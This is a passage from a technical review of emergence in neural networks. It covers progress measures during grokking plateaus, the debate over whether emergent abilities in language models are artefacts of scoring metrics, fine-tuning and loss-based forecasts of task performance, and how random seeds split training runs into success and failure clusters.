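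Comparing a model with its own final state can guarantee the appearance of progress. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) finds grokking in a learning method that uses no neural network. It measures how closely the input directions the model responds to match those of the same model at the end of training. This match improves gradually while the test loss is flat. The gradual improvement is a real finding about how the model changes, but the match must reach 100% at the end of any run, even one that learns nothing useful, because the final model is then compared with itself. The Euclidean distance to the final weights has the same defect.

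Networks that grok modular addition develop periodic patterns in their hidden units before they generalise. Mehendale and Chopra found that the same periodicity also rose in every network that failed to generalise within its training budget, so the rise did not show that generalisation was near. Some of these networks might have generalised with more time, since weaker weight decay slows grokking.

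In a related criticism, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Progress Measures* that existing measures reveal properties networks have when weight decay has had nearly its full effect, but don't prove that those properties are necessary. They formally define a progress measure of a phenomenon as a function of the weights and the training step that shows whether the phenomenon has occurred. This definition is too permissive, because in any single run the step number alone would qualify if the cutoff were chosen afterwards.

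For modular arithmetic, they propose their own measure, the average distance between the network's representations of consecutive numbers. It is easy to compute and doesn't require knowing the frequencies, and they report that it follows the test loss almost exactly. But because it follows the test loss so closely, it gives little advance warning of a drop in that loss. It also falls whenever weight decay shrinks all the representations together, even if their arrangement stays the same.

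A measure can also fail to show the relevant change. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to tell whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. In the four runs they examined, the plateau lasted thousands of epochs, but a version of the restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. The distance the weights had moved from their starting values, which Barak and colleagues had used to reveal progress on sparse parity, levelled off early and then hardly changed. So neither a flat measure nor a rising one proves whether a capability is developing.

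### Partly working or only prepared

Internal progress can mean that a capability already works in part, or only that the network has acquired something it will need. The clearest sign that a capability partly works is success on some inputs or outputs. The network in the moving-sum task could produce the first output during the plateau, but that only required copying a number, which is a different skill from adding two. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes a better example, in transformers trained to combine memorised facts. A circuit for combining facts formed early but worked on only some of them. Further training gradually extended it to facts that the network had rarely combined in training. A test on only the last of these facts would show the capability appearing late, even though the network had been using the same circuit on other facts for some time.

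Quiet features are usually prerequisites for an ability the network does not yet have. A network that represents the carry but cannot yet combine it with the input bits predicts most of the output no better than a network that does not represent the carry. Barez and colleagues mention two similar cases from language. In models that learn to fill in missing words, attention patterns that follow grammatical structure appear before the models do better on a grammar test, and suppressing the patterns delays that improvement. In models that learn facts, the circuits for recalling them form during a plateau, and performance then improves quickly.

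Grokking falls between these cases. By the middle of the plateau, the trigonometric circuit already contributes to the network's answers on the training pairs, since removing its frequencies makes those answers worse. It does not yet help on new pairs because the memorised solution interferes. The falling restricted loss shows that the output contains a usable signal, but it does not show that the network can use that signal, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the network can partly add and something else hides the ability. Besides removing interference, the restricted loss keeps only waves that depend on a + b. This imposes the rule that only the sum matters, which is a large part of what the network has to learn.

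Researchers can test how much of a capability a network already has by seeing what it takes to make the capability appear early. If removing an obstacle is enough, the network already had the capability in some form. If they have to supply a missing part, as Baherwani and colleagues did when they pasted in attention patterns from a later checkpoint, the network had only the other parts. The test is sometimes ambiguous, because a filter built from the finished circuit both removes and supplies something.

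Progress during the plateau can also be measured without knowing the final circuit, by briefly changing the training and seeing how the time of generalisation shifts. Lin and Wang raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. They repeated this from hundreds of points along each plateau. In their main example, the network had memorised its training set by epoch 375 and generalised after epoch 9,000. Changes made before about epoch 5,000 shifted the time of generalisation with no consistent pattern. After about epoch 5,500, more weight decay reliably made the network generalise sooner and less made it generalise later, with larger changes having larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance then, and the standard measures gave no indication that the network would generalise.

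This counts against a memoryless wait in these networks, because a wait that ended by chance would not respond so regularly to small changes. The result may not carry over to language models. Each update used the whole training set, so training had none of the sampling noise that the theory of chance alignment depends on. Lin and Wang also chose their runs for the main task from the 105 in 1,000 that had a long plateau followed by a sharp rise, although they found similar behaviour in modular addition without selection. Their method shows that the second half of the plateau differs from the first, and that by epoch 5,500 the network's state largely determines how soon it will generalise, but it does not reveal what the network has learned by then.

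## How the choice of measurement creates or hides a jump

The best-known claims about sudden abilities come from comparing the test scores of fully trained language models of different sizes. The way a test is scored can create or hide a jump in these comparisons.

### The plots of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Their main plots cover eight tests and five model families. Each prompt contained a few worked examples followed by a new question for the model to answer. The horizontal axis shows training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, on a logarithmic scale.

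OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of short additions, subtractions and multiplications, as did Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion. On MMLU, a test of four-option questions on 57 subjects from history to law, the versions of DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters scored about 25%, the same as guessing, while the largest versions did far better.

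The plots have few points in the range where the jump appears. No Gopher model lies between 7 and 280 billion parameters, and the larger model took about 43 times as much compute to train as the smaller one. The score could have climbed steadily across that gap. The size at which models start to beat chance also varies between model families. On 14 tasks, Google's PaLM did better than chance at 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 at 175 billion and LaMDA at 137 billion still scored at chance, probably because PaLM had better data or a different design.

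Wei and colleagues recognised that scoring might partly explain the jumps, since a test that requires a long answer to be exactly right can hide gradual improvement. They doubted it was the whole explanation, because many of the jumps were on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer.

### Two scores with a threshold

In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that a model's error on each token falls smoothly as the model grows, and that researchers create the jump by choosing a *threshold metric*, which counts a success only when an underlying quantity passes a cutoff.

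Exact match is one such score. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p³⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Tokens right, on average | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 of 30 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27 of 30 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 of 30 | 74% |

On a test of 200 questions, the first model would most likely score zero. If accuracy per token rose at a constant rate from 0 to 1 during training, the transition share for accuracy per token would be 0.89. For whole answers it would be only 0.07, because the fraction answered correctly rises from 10% to 90% while accuracy per token rises from 0.926 to 0.996.

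In the product-of-parts model, the same multiplication determined the gradient and so delayed the learning itself. Here, a researcher multiplies the probabilities after training, so the choice of score does not change the network.

Exact match does not always make a rise steeper, however. In the model that Schaeffer and colleagues use as an illustration, the loss per token is (c/N)^a for a network with N parameters, where a and c are positive constants. An answer of L tokens is then right with probability

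exp(−L · (c/N)^a).

Under this formula, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% when N grows by a factor of about 22^(1/a), whatever the value of L. That is a factor of 22 if a is 1 and nearly 500 if a is 0.5. Longer answers shift the rise to larger models but don't change its width on a logarithmic axis. For this rise to happen within a tenfold increase in size, a would have to be about 1.3, but the exponents for language models' overall loss are well below 1. If a family of models did improve that fast, its loss on the answer's tokens must also have fallen unusually fast, and exact match would explain only part of the jump.

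The independence assumption also matters, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that it is false. If a model got every token right in 90% of its answers and every token wrong in the rest, its accuracy per token would be 0.90, but its exact-match score would be 90% instead of the 4% expected under independence.

The usual multiple-choice score has a different kind of threshold. A question scores 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. If the right option has a probability of 39.6% and a wrong one has 40.4%, moving one percentage point from the wrong option to the right one changes the score from 0 to 1.

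A test has many questions, though, and their answers need not switch from wrong to right at the same time. Suppose the right option's lead over the strongest wrong option is spread evenly across questions, from −20 to +20 percentage points. Adding one point to every lead then raises accuracy only from 50% to 52.5%. If all the leads were between −1 and 0, the same change would raise accuracy from 0% to 100%. A threshold on each question therefore produces a jump in the average only if many questions are close to the threshold at the same time.

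### What the reply tested

Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers seemed to jump. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the curve became smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, so its apparent zero had come from using too few questions.

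This is good evidence about those two tasks, because only the scoring changed. But only four models were available, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so these data could not have shown a sharp change between those two sizes, whichever score was used.

They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that Wei had labelled emergent were measured with exact match or the multiple-choice score. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two scores.

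They also searched for jumps automatically, using a formula that divides the difference between the best and worst results by the typical difference between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5 on this formula, too low to count as emergent. The formula can also give too high a score. Five models scoring 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.0%, 1.1% and 2.1% would get 11, although the largest gain is one percentage point.

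Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct pictures improved smoothly with size when judged by average error. When they counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that the choice of score can create a jump, but whether it explains a particular jump in a language model has to be tested in each case.

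The paper concludes that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it allows that others may be genuine. Schaeffer went further in an article from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The experiments support the paper's more cautious claim better than Schaeffer's later one.

Wei and colleagues had already tried scores that give partial credit on three tasks with written answers, and the jumps remained. Two of those scores, BLEU and ROUGE, compare the words and phrases of an answer with those of a reference. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that both scores also rise sharply as answers improve. BLEU in its usual form multiplies the proportions of matching single words and matching runs of two, three and four words, so a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no run of four.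 This weakens the argument that the partial-credit results ruled out a measurement artefact.

### A smooth score that rises for the wrong reason

Replacing accuracy with a continuous score can cause the opposite error and hide a real jump. Suppose a question has four options, labelled A to D, and a small model gives the four letters a combined probability of 1%, divided equally. The right letter gets 0.25%, which is a loss of 5.99. A larger model has learned that the answer must be one of the four letters and gives each of them 25%, for a loss of 1.39. The loss has fallen by 77%, yet neither model gives the right option a higher probability than the others. If a still larger model suddenly learned to answer the questions correctly, that jump would look like the last part of a long, smooth improvement in the loss.

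In January 2026, Michaud used this case to argue against the view that emergence is only an artefact of measurement. A smooth curve shows that something improved gradually, but it can be a different skill from the one the test is meant to measure.

One can separate the two skills by splitting the loss:

−ln P(right letter) = −ln P(any listed letter) − ln P(right letter, given a listed one).

The first term measures whether the model keeps to the options, and the second whether it prefers the right one. But the second term can fall without any gain in knowledge. Wei and colleagues measured the probabilities that LaMDA models gave to right and wrong options on three multiple-choice tasks. As the models grew, the average log-probability rose for both the right and the wrong options. They explain that this can happen even when the probabilities of the options add up to 100%, because larger models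 give fewer extreme probabilities, and probabilities near zero greatly lower the average log-probability.

An example with two options makes this clearer. The Brier score here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, so lower is better:

| Model | Average probability of the right option | Average loss | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 99% to an option picked at random | 50% | 2.31 | 0.49 | 50% |
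| Gives 50% to each option | 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Gives 90% to the right option | 90% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |

The second model is less confident than the first but no better at identifying the right option. This drop in confidence accounts for nearly three quarters of the total fall in loss and half the fall in the Brier score. The average probability assigned to the right option stays at 50% until the model can tell the options apart, so it is a better measure of that ability.

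Wei's explanation competes with Michaud's, because normalising the probabilities over the listed options would remove any shift of probability towards those options. Both effects could be present. Under either explanation, the loss improved before the models could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the LaMDA results, the two averages separated at some model size, and accuracy rose substantially as they did. This evidence is fairly noisy, because one of the three tasks had only 32 questions.

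The same problem affects part of the argument that jumps are a mirage. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they replaced accuracy with the Brier score. Some of that smooth improvement could have come from the models guessing less confidently, and the Brier curve alone isn't enough to rule this out.

On the three tasks with written answers, the loss improved while accuracy was still near zero, so accuracy had hidden some progress. But the loss began to fall faster at about the size where accuracy began to rise, so the threshold exaggerated a change that was also visible in the loss.

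### Fine-tuning as another readout

A model's score depends on how researchers draw out its abilities as well as how they mark its answers. A model may fail a task when given a few examples in the prompt but succeed after *fine-tuning*, a short period of extra training on that task.

The model size at which an ability appears can depend heavily on design and training, as the history recounted by Wei and colleagues shows. Fine-tuning on written instructions at first seemed to help only models of about 68 billion parameters and to harm those of 8 billion or fewer. Another group soon made it work in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. OpenAI then combined fine-tuning with human feedback, and human raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to much larger ones.

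Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the effect systematically. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of language models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four tests, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They described performance with a line that is flat until the model's loss on general text falls to a value E and then rises in proportion to the further fall:

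performance = A · max(E − loss, 0) + B.

Fine-tuning moved the bend at E towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. Models of different sizes with the same general loss behaved alike, both before and after fine-tuning. The researchers fitted a curve to the position of the bend for different amounts of data, then extrapolated it to the few examples that fit in a prompt. They predicted where larger models would begin to succeed with prompting alone, using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, almost all of which scored no better than chance.

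On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true value of the loss. The researchers could make it when models had received less than a quarter of the necessary compute for MMLU, about a quarter for GSM8K, and about half for the other two tests. They also predicted that models in Meta's Llama 2 family, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, would start to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. No Llama 2 model of that size existed to test this.

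A flat score under prompting therefore does not show that a model has learned nothing relevant to the task. It is less clear what the fine-tuned score measures, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up a change that pretraining would have made later. The smallest useful datasets often had only a few hundred examples, which seems too few to build a complex skill from nothing. But adding data had a steady effect, which suggests that the skill was not already complete. Some of the gain was also trivial, since a model can score 2.6% on GSM8K by always giving the most common answer in the training set.

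The model that Sun and colleagues trained on robot-sorting puzzles needed hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning before it succeeded, so its final score is better evidence of what it could learn than of what it could do before that training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) avoids this problem by studying what performance is attainable after further training for a given amount of pretraining compute.

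In experiments by Snell and colleagues, fine-tuning moved the bend but did not remove it. The fine-tuned models' performance also stayed flat until their loss was low enough, then improved.

### How often loss predicts a test score

If test scores followed loss smoothly, small models would be enough to predict the abilities of large ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often they do. They re-examined 46 tests from an earlier project that had trained models of many sizes on several collections of text. A test counted as predictable if its score y closely followed

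y = a · e^(cx) + b,

where x is the loss on text held back from training and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tests, or 39%, met this standard.

The other 61% showed five kinds of irregularity, only one of which was sudden improvement, where an S-shaped curve fits better. In the other four, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, were too noisy to fit, or had no trend.

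Some of the irregularity came from the tests and the choice of models. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in this project but improved steadily in a second one, which used different prompts and a different number of options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because the models there covered too narrow a range of loss. On a test of conversational questions, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which training collection seemed to produce better models.

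Other researchers report more success in predicting task performance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. The exact-match model above has the same form, since the logarithm of its success rate is −L · (c/N)^a. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts scores from compute and the context a model receives. Its fits held for new models across a thousandfold range of compute.

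Such results do not contradict the 39%, because they concern particular tests and controlled families of models. They also tend to concern models that can already do some of the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a law with two fitted constants that works when scores on a test are above chance. Snell and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that OpenAI had predicted scores at a thousand times the compute, but for models that were already improving, while their own predictions reached four times the compute for models that were still guessing. A forecast would be most useful while scores are still flat, but those scores provide the least information for making one.

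Task scores are hard to predict from a model's average loss partly because the average leaves out too much. It could fall because the model predicts commas and common phrases better, even if its arithmetic has not improved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises the common method of passing this average through an S-shaped curve, and instead trains a network to predict future scores from the losses on individual tokens and the model's past scores.

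*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier studies as showing that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. Its own experiments, on tuning small models, rely on an earlier finding that models trained to the same loss on the same data have the same capabilities, even when their size and design differ. The rule has exceptions, since *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites models with identical loss that performed quite differently. Even if the rule held exactly, capabilities could still jump, because every model with a loss of 2.0 could fail a task that every model with a loss of 1.9 passes.

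### The jumps that remain

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Both scores stayed flat until the loss on general text fell below a certain value, then improved, just as accuracy did. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern with a score based on probability on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, so a cutoff in the scoring cannot explain these results.

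However, these tests show only a bend, which is a much weaker form of discreteness than a jump. The formula that Snell and colleagues fitted is continuous at E. Performance starts to rise there and then grows in proportion to the fall in loss, which takes more and more compute. The ability therefore begins at a fairly definite point but passes through many intermediate levels.

Other cases are closer to all-or-nothing. The jumps in the Pythia copying task appeared in the probability of the correct token, and Zhao and colleagues found that runs with different seeds still formed separate clusters under a continuous score. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty, and presents this as a strong argument against the mirage explanation.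 The result does show that some thresholds in size are real. But layers come in whole numbers, so there is no network in between to test, and a network that cannot solve the whole problem might still earn partial credit.

Better measurement can therefore remove a score of zero caused by too few questions, or a late rise caused by requiring every token to be right. It cannot remove a change that also appears in the average probability of the right answer. Rescoring also cannot show what happens between two model sizes, which requires training the models in between.

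Even where a smoother score removes the jump, the threshold may be what matters in practice. A program with one wrong token often fails to run, so a programmer gains little as accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and a great deal as it rises to 0.99. Exact match therefore shows when the network becomes useful, even though edit distance correctly shows that the network changes gradually.

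## Why near-identical training runs can end in success or failure

Besides rescoring existing networks, researchers can test discreteness by training the same network many times with different random seeds. If a capability is all-or-nothing, the final results should form two clusters, one for runs that learned it and one for runs that didn't.

A single learning curve shows how quickly one network passed through the intermediate states, but not whether another network could have stopped in one of them. An average score across runs doesn't show this either. If the average at some model size is 40%, every run may have scored about 40%, which would make the capability a matter of degree, or two runs in five may have scored 100% and the others zero.

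The test works only when some runs succeed and others fail. If a circuit forms abruptly at nearly the same point in every run, as the induction heads studied by Aoyama and colleagues did, all the runs end in one cluster.

### One run at each size

Suppose the chance that a run succeeds is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% at four successive model sizes, and that each run scores either 0 or 100. A researcher who trains one network per size will see one of these results:

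| Scores, from smallest to largest | How often | What the curve suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 15% | a threshold at the largest size |
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 36% | a threshold at the third size |
| 0, 100, 100, 100 | 24% | a threshold at the second size |
| Any order that includes a drop | 21% | larger networks can lose the ability |
| All four the same | 3% | size makes no difference |

Three in four researchers would see one clean jump, but they would disagree about where it was. The average score over many runs would rise without a jump. The most common score would jump from 0 to 100 between the second and third sizes, even though the chance of success rises by 30 points there, the same as between the first and second.

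This differs from the mirage that Schaeffer and colleagues described, because here the runs really do differ.

### Hundreds of runs on counting and addition

Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (first posted in February 2025 and revised a year later). They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write out every whole number from one to the other. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers, starting from the last digit, with each digit labelled to mark its place.

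The researchers tested the networks on inputs longer than any in training, to find out whether networks that had mastered the shorter inputs had learned a method that extends to longer ones. Counting sequences had at most 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test, while the numbers to be added had at most 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. The researchers varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer separately, and at each size they trained 250 networks on counting and 200 on addition.

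At many network sizes, the runs' addition scores fell into a high cluster and a low one. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average over all runs rose much more smoothly. The researchers counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the answers exactly right. The proportion of successful runs and the average score among them both rose gradually with size, except for a jump between two and three layers.

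They also plotted a separate curve for each seed across the sizes, which is what a researcher who did only one run per size would see. In the counting task, seed 93 gave the most abrupt curve and seed 205 the smoothest, with the same data and settings. These are the extremes of 250 curves, so two typical curves would differ less. A curve jumps when runs at neighbouring sizes fall in different clusters, and it looks smooth when all the runs fall in one cluster whose scores shift slowly with size.

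Larger networks also did worse in one case on the counting task. With four layers, adding attention heads at first lowered the average score and then raised it. The average fell because a smaller proportion of runs got more than half the answers right, but the average among those runs rose throughout. A researcher with one run per size might have concluded that adding heads destroys the ability to count, although the networks that could count were getting better at it.

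### A threshold below the gradual rise

The high cluster appeared suddenly, without the low cluster first drifting upwards and slowly dividing. In the smallest networks, no run could add the longer numbers, but at three layers, or at two heads per layer, some runs were already among the best. Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which the high cluster appeared as the minimum capacity that the task requires. This was well below the size at which a run was more likely to succeed than to fail.

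The counting task gave similar evidence. One-layer networks counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had seen in training, but all of them failed at 60 numbers, regardless of how many heads they had.

The gradual rise in the chance of success above the minimum capacity is therefore only part of the explanation, because at the minimum the chance seems to jump from zero. The evidence for this jump is limited. Layers and heads come in whole numbers, and going from one head to two doubles the network's width, so the experiments could have missed a gradual rise in between. Also, 200 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5%, so a few networks below the apparent minimum might succeed if someone trained thousands.

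### Whether the score creates the clusters

Both tasks count an answer as correct only if every token is right, which can split runs into two clusters by accuracy even when their error rates per token form only one. Suppose the runs' error rates per digit are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in 100,000 up to 1, and errors are independent. With 40-digit answers, 48% of the runs would get more than 90% of the answers right, 25% would get fewer than 10% right, and only 27% would fall in between.

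Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced exact match with a continuous measure. They took the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer and averaged it over all answers. An ordinary average over tokens would have hidden the failures, because a failing network still predicts most tokens correctly. The clusters remained at the sizes where exact match had shown them, both with this measure and with the lowest probability the network gave to any correct token.

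The failing runs were less tightly clustered under the continuous measure, especially in the counting task, where their losses varied widely. The successful runs were more alike. This fits the idea that a network either has or lacks a method that extends to long inputs, but it also means that "failure" covers networks that are wrong to very different degrees.

### Multiple-choice questions in a language model

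Training a modern language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues retrained part of an existing one. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output matrix with random weights. They then trained the whole model on a mixture of English news and multiple-choice questions, and tested it on MMLU. Across 80 runs with 10% multiple-choice data, the results formed more than one cluster, and Hartigan's dip test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001).

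The clusters remained under a continuous measure here too, and in some conditions it revealed clusters that accuracy had hidden. With only 5% multiple-choice data, many of the weaker models had similar accuracy but distinctly different losses. One possible reason is that only some of them had learned the answer format. A model that divides its probability equally among the listed letters has a lower loss than one that gives them almost no probability, but both are guessing, so their accuracy is the same.

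The answer format also limits what the experiment can show about knowledge. To answer correctly, a model must know the subject and respond with one of the listed letters, and Zhao and colleagues attribute sudden gains on MMLU to the second requirement. All 80 copies started with the same weights in their remaining layers, which hold most of what the original model had learned, so the failing copies had probably not relearned how to answer in the required form. The clusters are therefore evidence that this small skill is nearly all-or-nothing, but not that knowledge of law or history is acquired that way. The test is also artificial because the random weights damaged a trained model, and the copies had to relearn the skill rather than learn it for the first time.

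Two clusters on a test could also arise because some runs failed altogether. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained a language model eight times with different initial weights and data orders. Five runs ended with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Those three would probably do worse on almost any test, so a low-scoring cluster of such runs would be weak evidence about a particular capability. Zhao and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment, because the distribution of training loss across the 80 copies had a single, smooth peak.

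### The same check on single tokens

Most test scores vary little between seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained Pythia models with additional seeds and found that average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests was similar across the ten runs at each size. The exceptions were two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss spiked during training.

Two runs with the same average score often get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on individual questions, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. All-or-nothing differences that cancel out in the average could explain this disagreement, but questions on which a model is nearly undecided would also produce it.

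In January 2026, Michaud looked for such differences in individual tokens of text. With one run at each size, the loss on some tokens seemed to drop sharply as the Pythia models grew. Michaud then tested the 160-million-parameter model on these tokens using runs with other seeds. On many of the tokens, some of these runs had made partial progress, so the apparent jump came from comparing two runs that happened to have very different losses. On some tokens, the results still looked discrete.

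The way the tokens were chosen explains part of this. If a token's loss drops sharply in one series of runs, it is more likely than most tokens to have had an unlucky smaller model or a lucky larger one, and further seeds will tend to produce results in between. But luck can also make a token look discrete. If each run had a 30% chance of making partial progress on any given token, ten runs would show no partial progress on about 3% of tokens, which would be many false cases among thousands of tokens.

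Partial progress on a token is also ambiguous, because several skills can help to predict the same word. A model that has one of them but lacks another would have an intermediate loss even if each skill were all-or-nothing. Michaud's check is good evidence that not every sharp drop in loss with model size is a jump in one skill, but it is weaker evidence that the skills themselves come in degrees.

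### Two rules that agree on the training data

A network may score low because it lacks a capability or because it has learned something else. Zhao and colleagues studied a clear case of this in small transformers that learned to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the network should produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" This requires moving the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, here "doesn't", and produces nonsense.

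In training, both rules always produced the same question. The test used only sentences on which the rules differ, so a network that follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that follows the simple rule scores 0%. The researchers varied a second part of the training data, in which the network only had to copy statements. Some of these statements had one clause in the middle of another, and such statements favour the correct rule.

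The researchers trained models on each mixture with 80 random seeds. When 10% of the copied statements favoured the correct rule, some runs scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. The average across seeds jumped from near zero to about 80% at the same mixture, so the chance of success doesn't always change gradually, at least at the spacing the researchers tested. Even when every copied statement favoured the correct rule, some runs still learned the simple one.

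The capability was close to all-or-nothing in networks with six layers but a matter of degree in networks with three. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the correct rule, the three-layer networks' scores clustered around 70%. Most six-layer runs scored 100%, some scored 0%, and few fell in between. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smaller networks lacked the capacity to apply either rule consistently.

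A network that scores 0% here has learned a complete but incorrect rule, and applies it as consistently as a successful network applies the correct one. The clusters therefore show that training tends to settle on one of two solutions, not that the failing runs have an unfinished circuit for the correct rule. The low clusters in counting and addition may have a similar cause, since those networks also learned methods that worked at the training lengths.

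Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, followed the same task during training, with 50 seeds for each mixture. Every run was perfect on sentences where the two rules agree. On sentences where the rules disagree, the runs that became stable ended at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture. The scores of the other runs rose and fell between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, so their final scores depend on when training stops. A score of 60% may therefore come from a network that is still moving between the two rules, rather than one that has settled at 60%.

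### How little it takes to change the outcome

The seed influences whether a run succeeds, but much smaller differences can also decide it. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters to add numbers modulo 10, and counted a run as successful if its best accuracy on unseen sums was at least 70%. Ootani trained each of 300 seeds twice, once with one processor thread and once with four, using the same initial weights and data both times. The number of threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds the results.

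The number of successful runs rose from 74 with one thread to 81 with four, but 49 seeds changed outcome, 21 from success to failure and 28 from failure to success. One seed fell from 80% to 0%. In a separate test of 100 seeds, switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed 19 outcomes, though the number of successes only fell from 86 to 85.

The seed still mattered a great deal. If it had no influence, one would expect about 115 of the 300 outcomes to differ between the two conditions, more than twice as many as did. But for roughly one seed in six, an error in the last decimal places was enough to change the outcome. With size and data fixed, the chance of success is therefore more stable than the outcome of any particular run.

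These results also contain intermediate outcomes. In a set of ten runs with stronger weight decay, nine reached the 70% cutoff but only seven reached 80%, so two peaked between 70% and 80%. Reporting only a success rate can therefore make results look bimodal when the underlying scores are more spread out.

### Runs that stop too soon

Some failed runs may only need more time. Ten of Ootani's runs learned to add, but they improved rapidly at different points, from about epoch 320 to epoch 760. If training had ended at epoch 500, only some would have counted as successes. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports a similar problem near the settings at which grokking stops happening, where chance can determine whether a network generalises within the 150,000-step limit.

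The number of runs caught midway between failure and success depends on how long the rise takes compared with how widely its starting times vary. If each run takes 2,000 steps to rise, and the starting times are spread evenly over 80,000 steps, only about 2.5% of runs, or two in 80, will be midway at any moment in that period. The clusters would be real, but like a small transition share, they would show only that each network changes quickly, not that any network had settled into failure.

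Runs can also form a cluster because they are on the same plateau when training stops. If training in Singh and colleagues' picture task had stopped while some runs were on the 50% plateau and others had finished, there would have been two clusters, even though the lower group was about to complete the circuit.

Training for longer can help show whether failed runs were only slow. Zhao and colleagues trained their counting and addition networks until they had converged on the training data, which makes late success less likely. But they also lowered the learning rate towards zero over the run, which makes a network settle even if it could still improve. The grammar task gives better evidence. Qin and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps and Zhao and colleagues for 600,000, and both found runs at 0% as well as at 100%. If the failures were only slow, twice as much training should have moved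 most of them above 0%.

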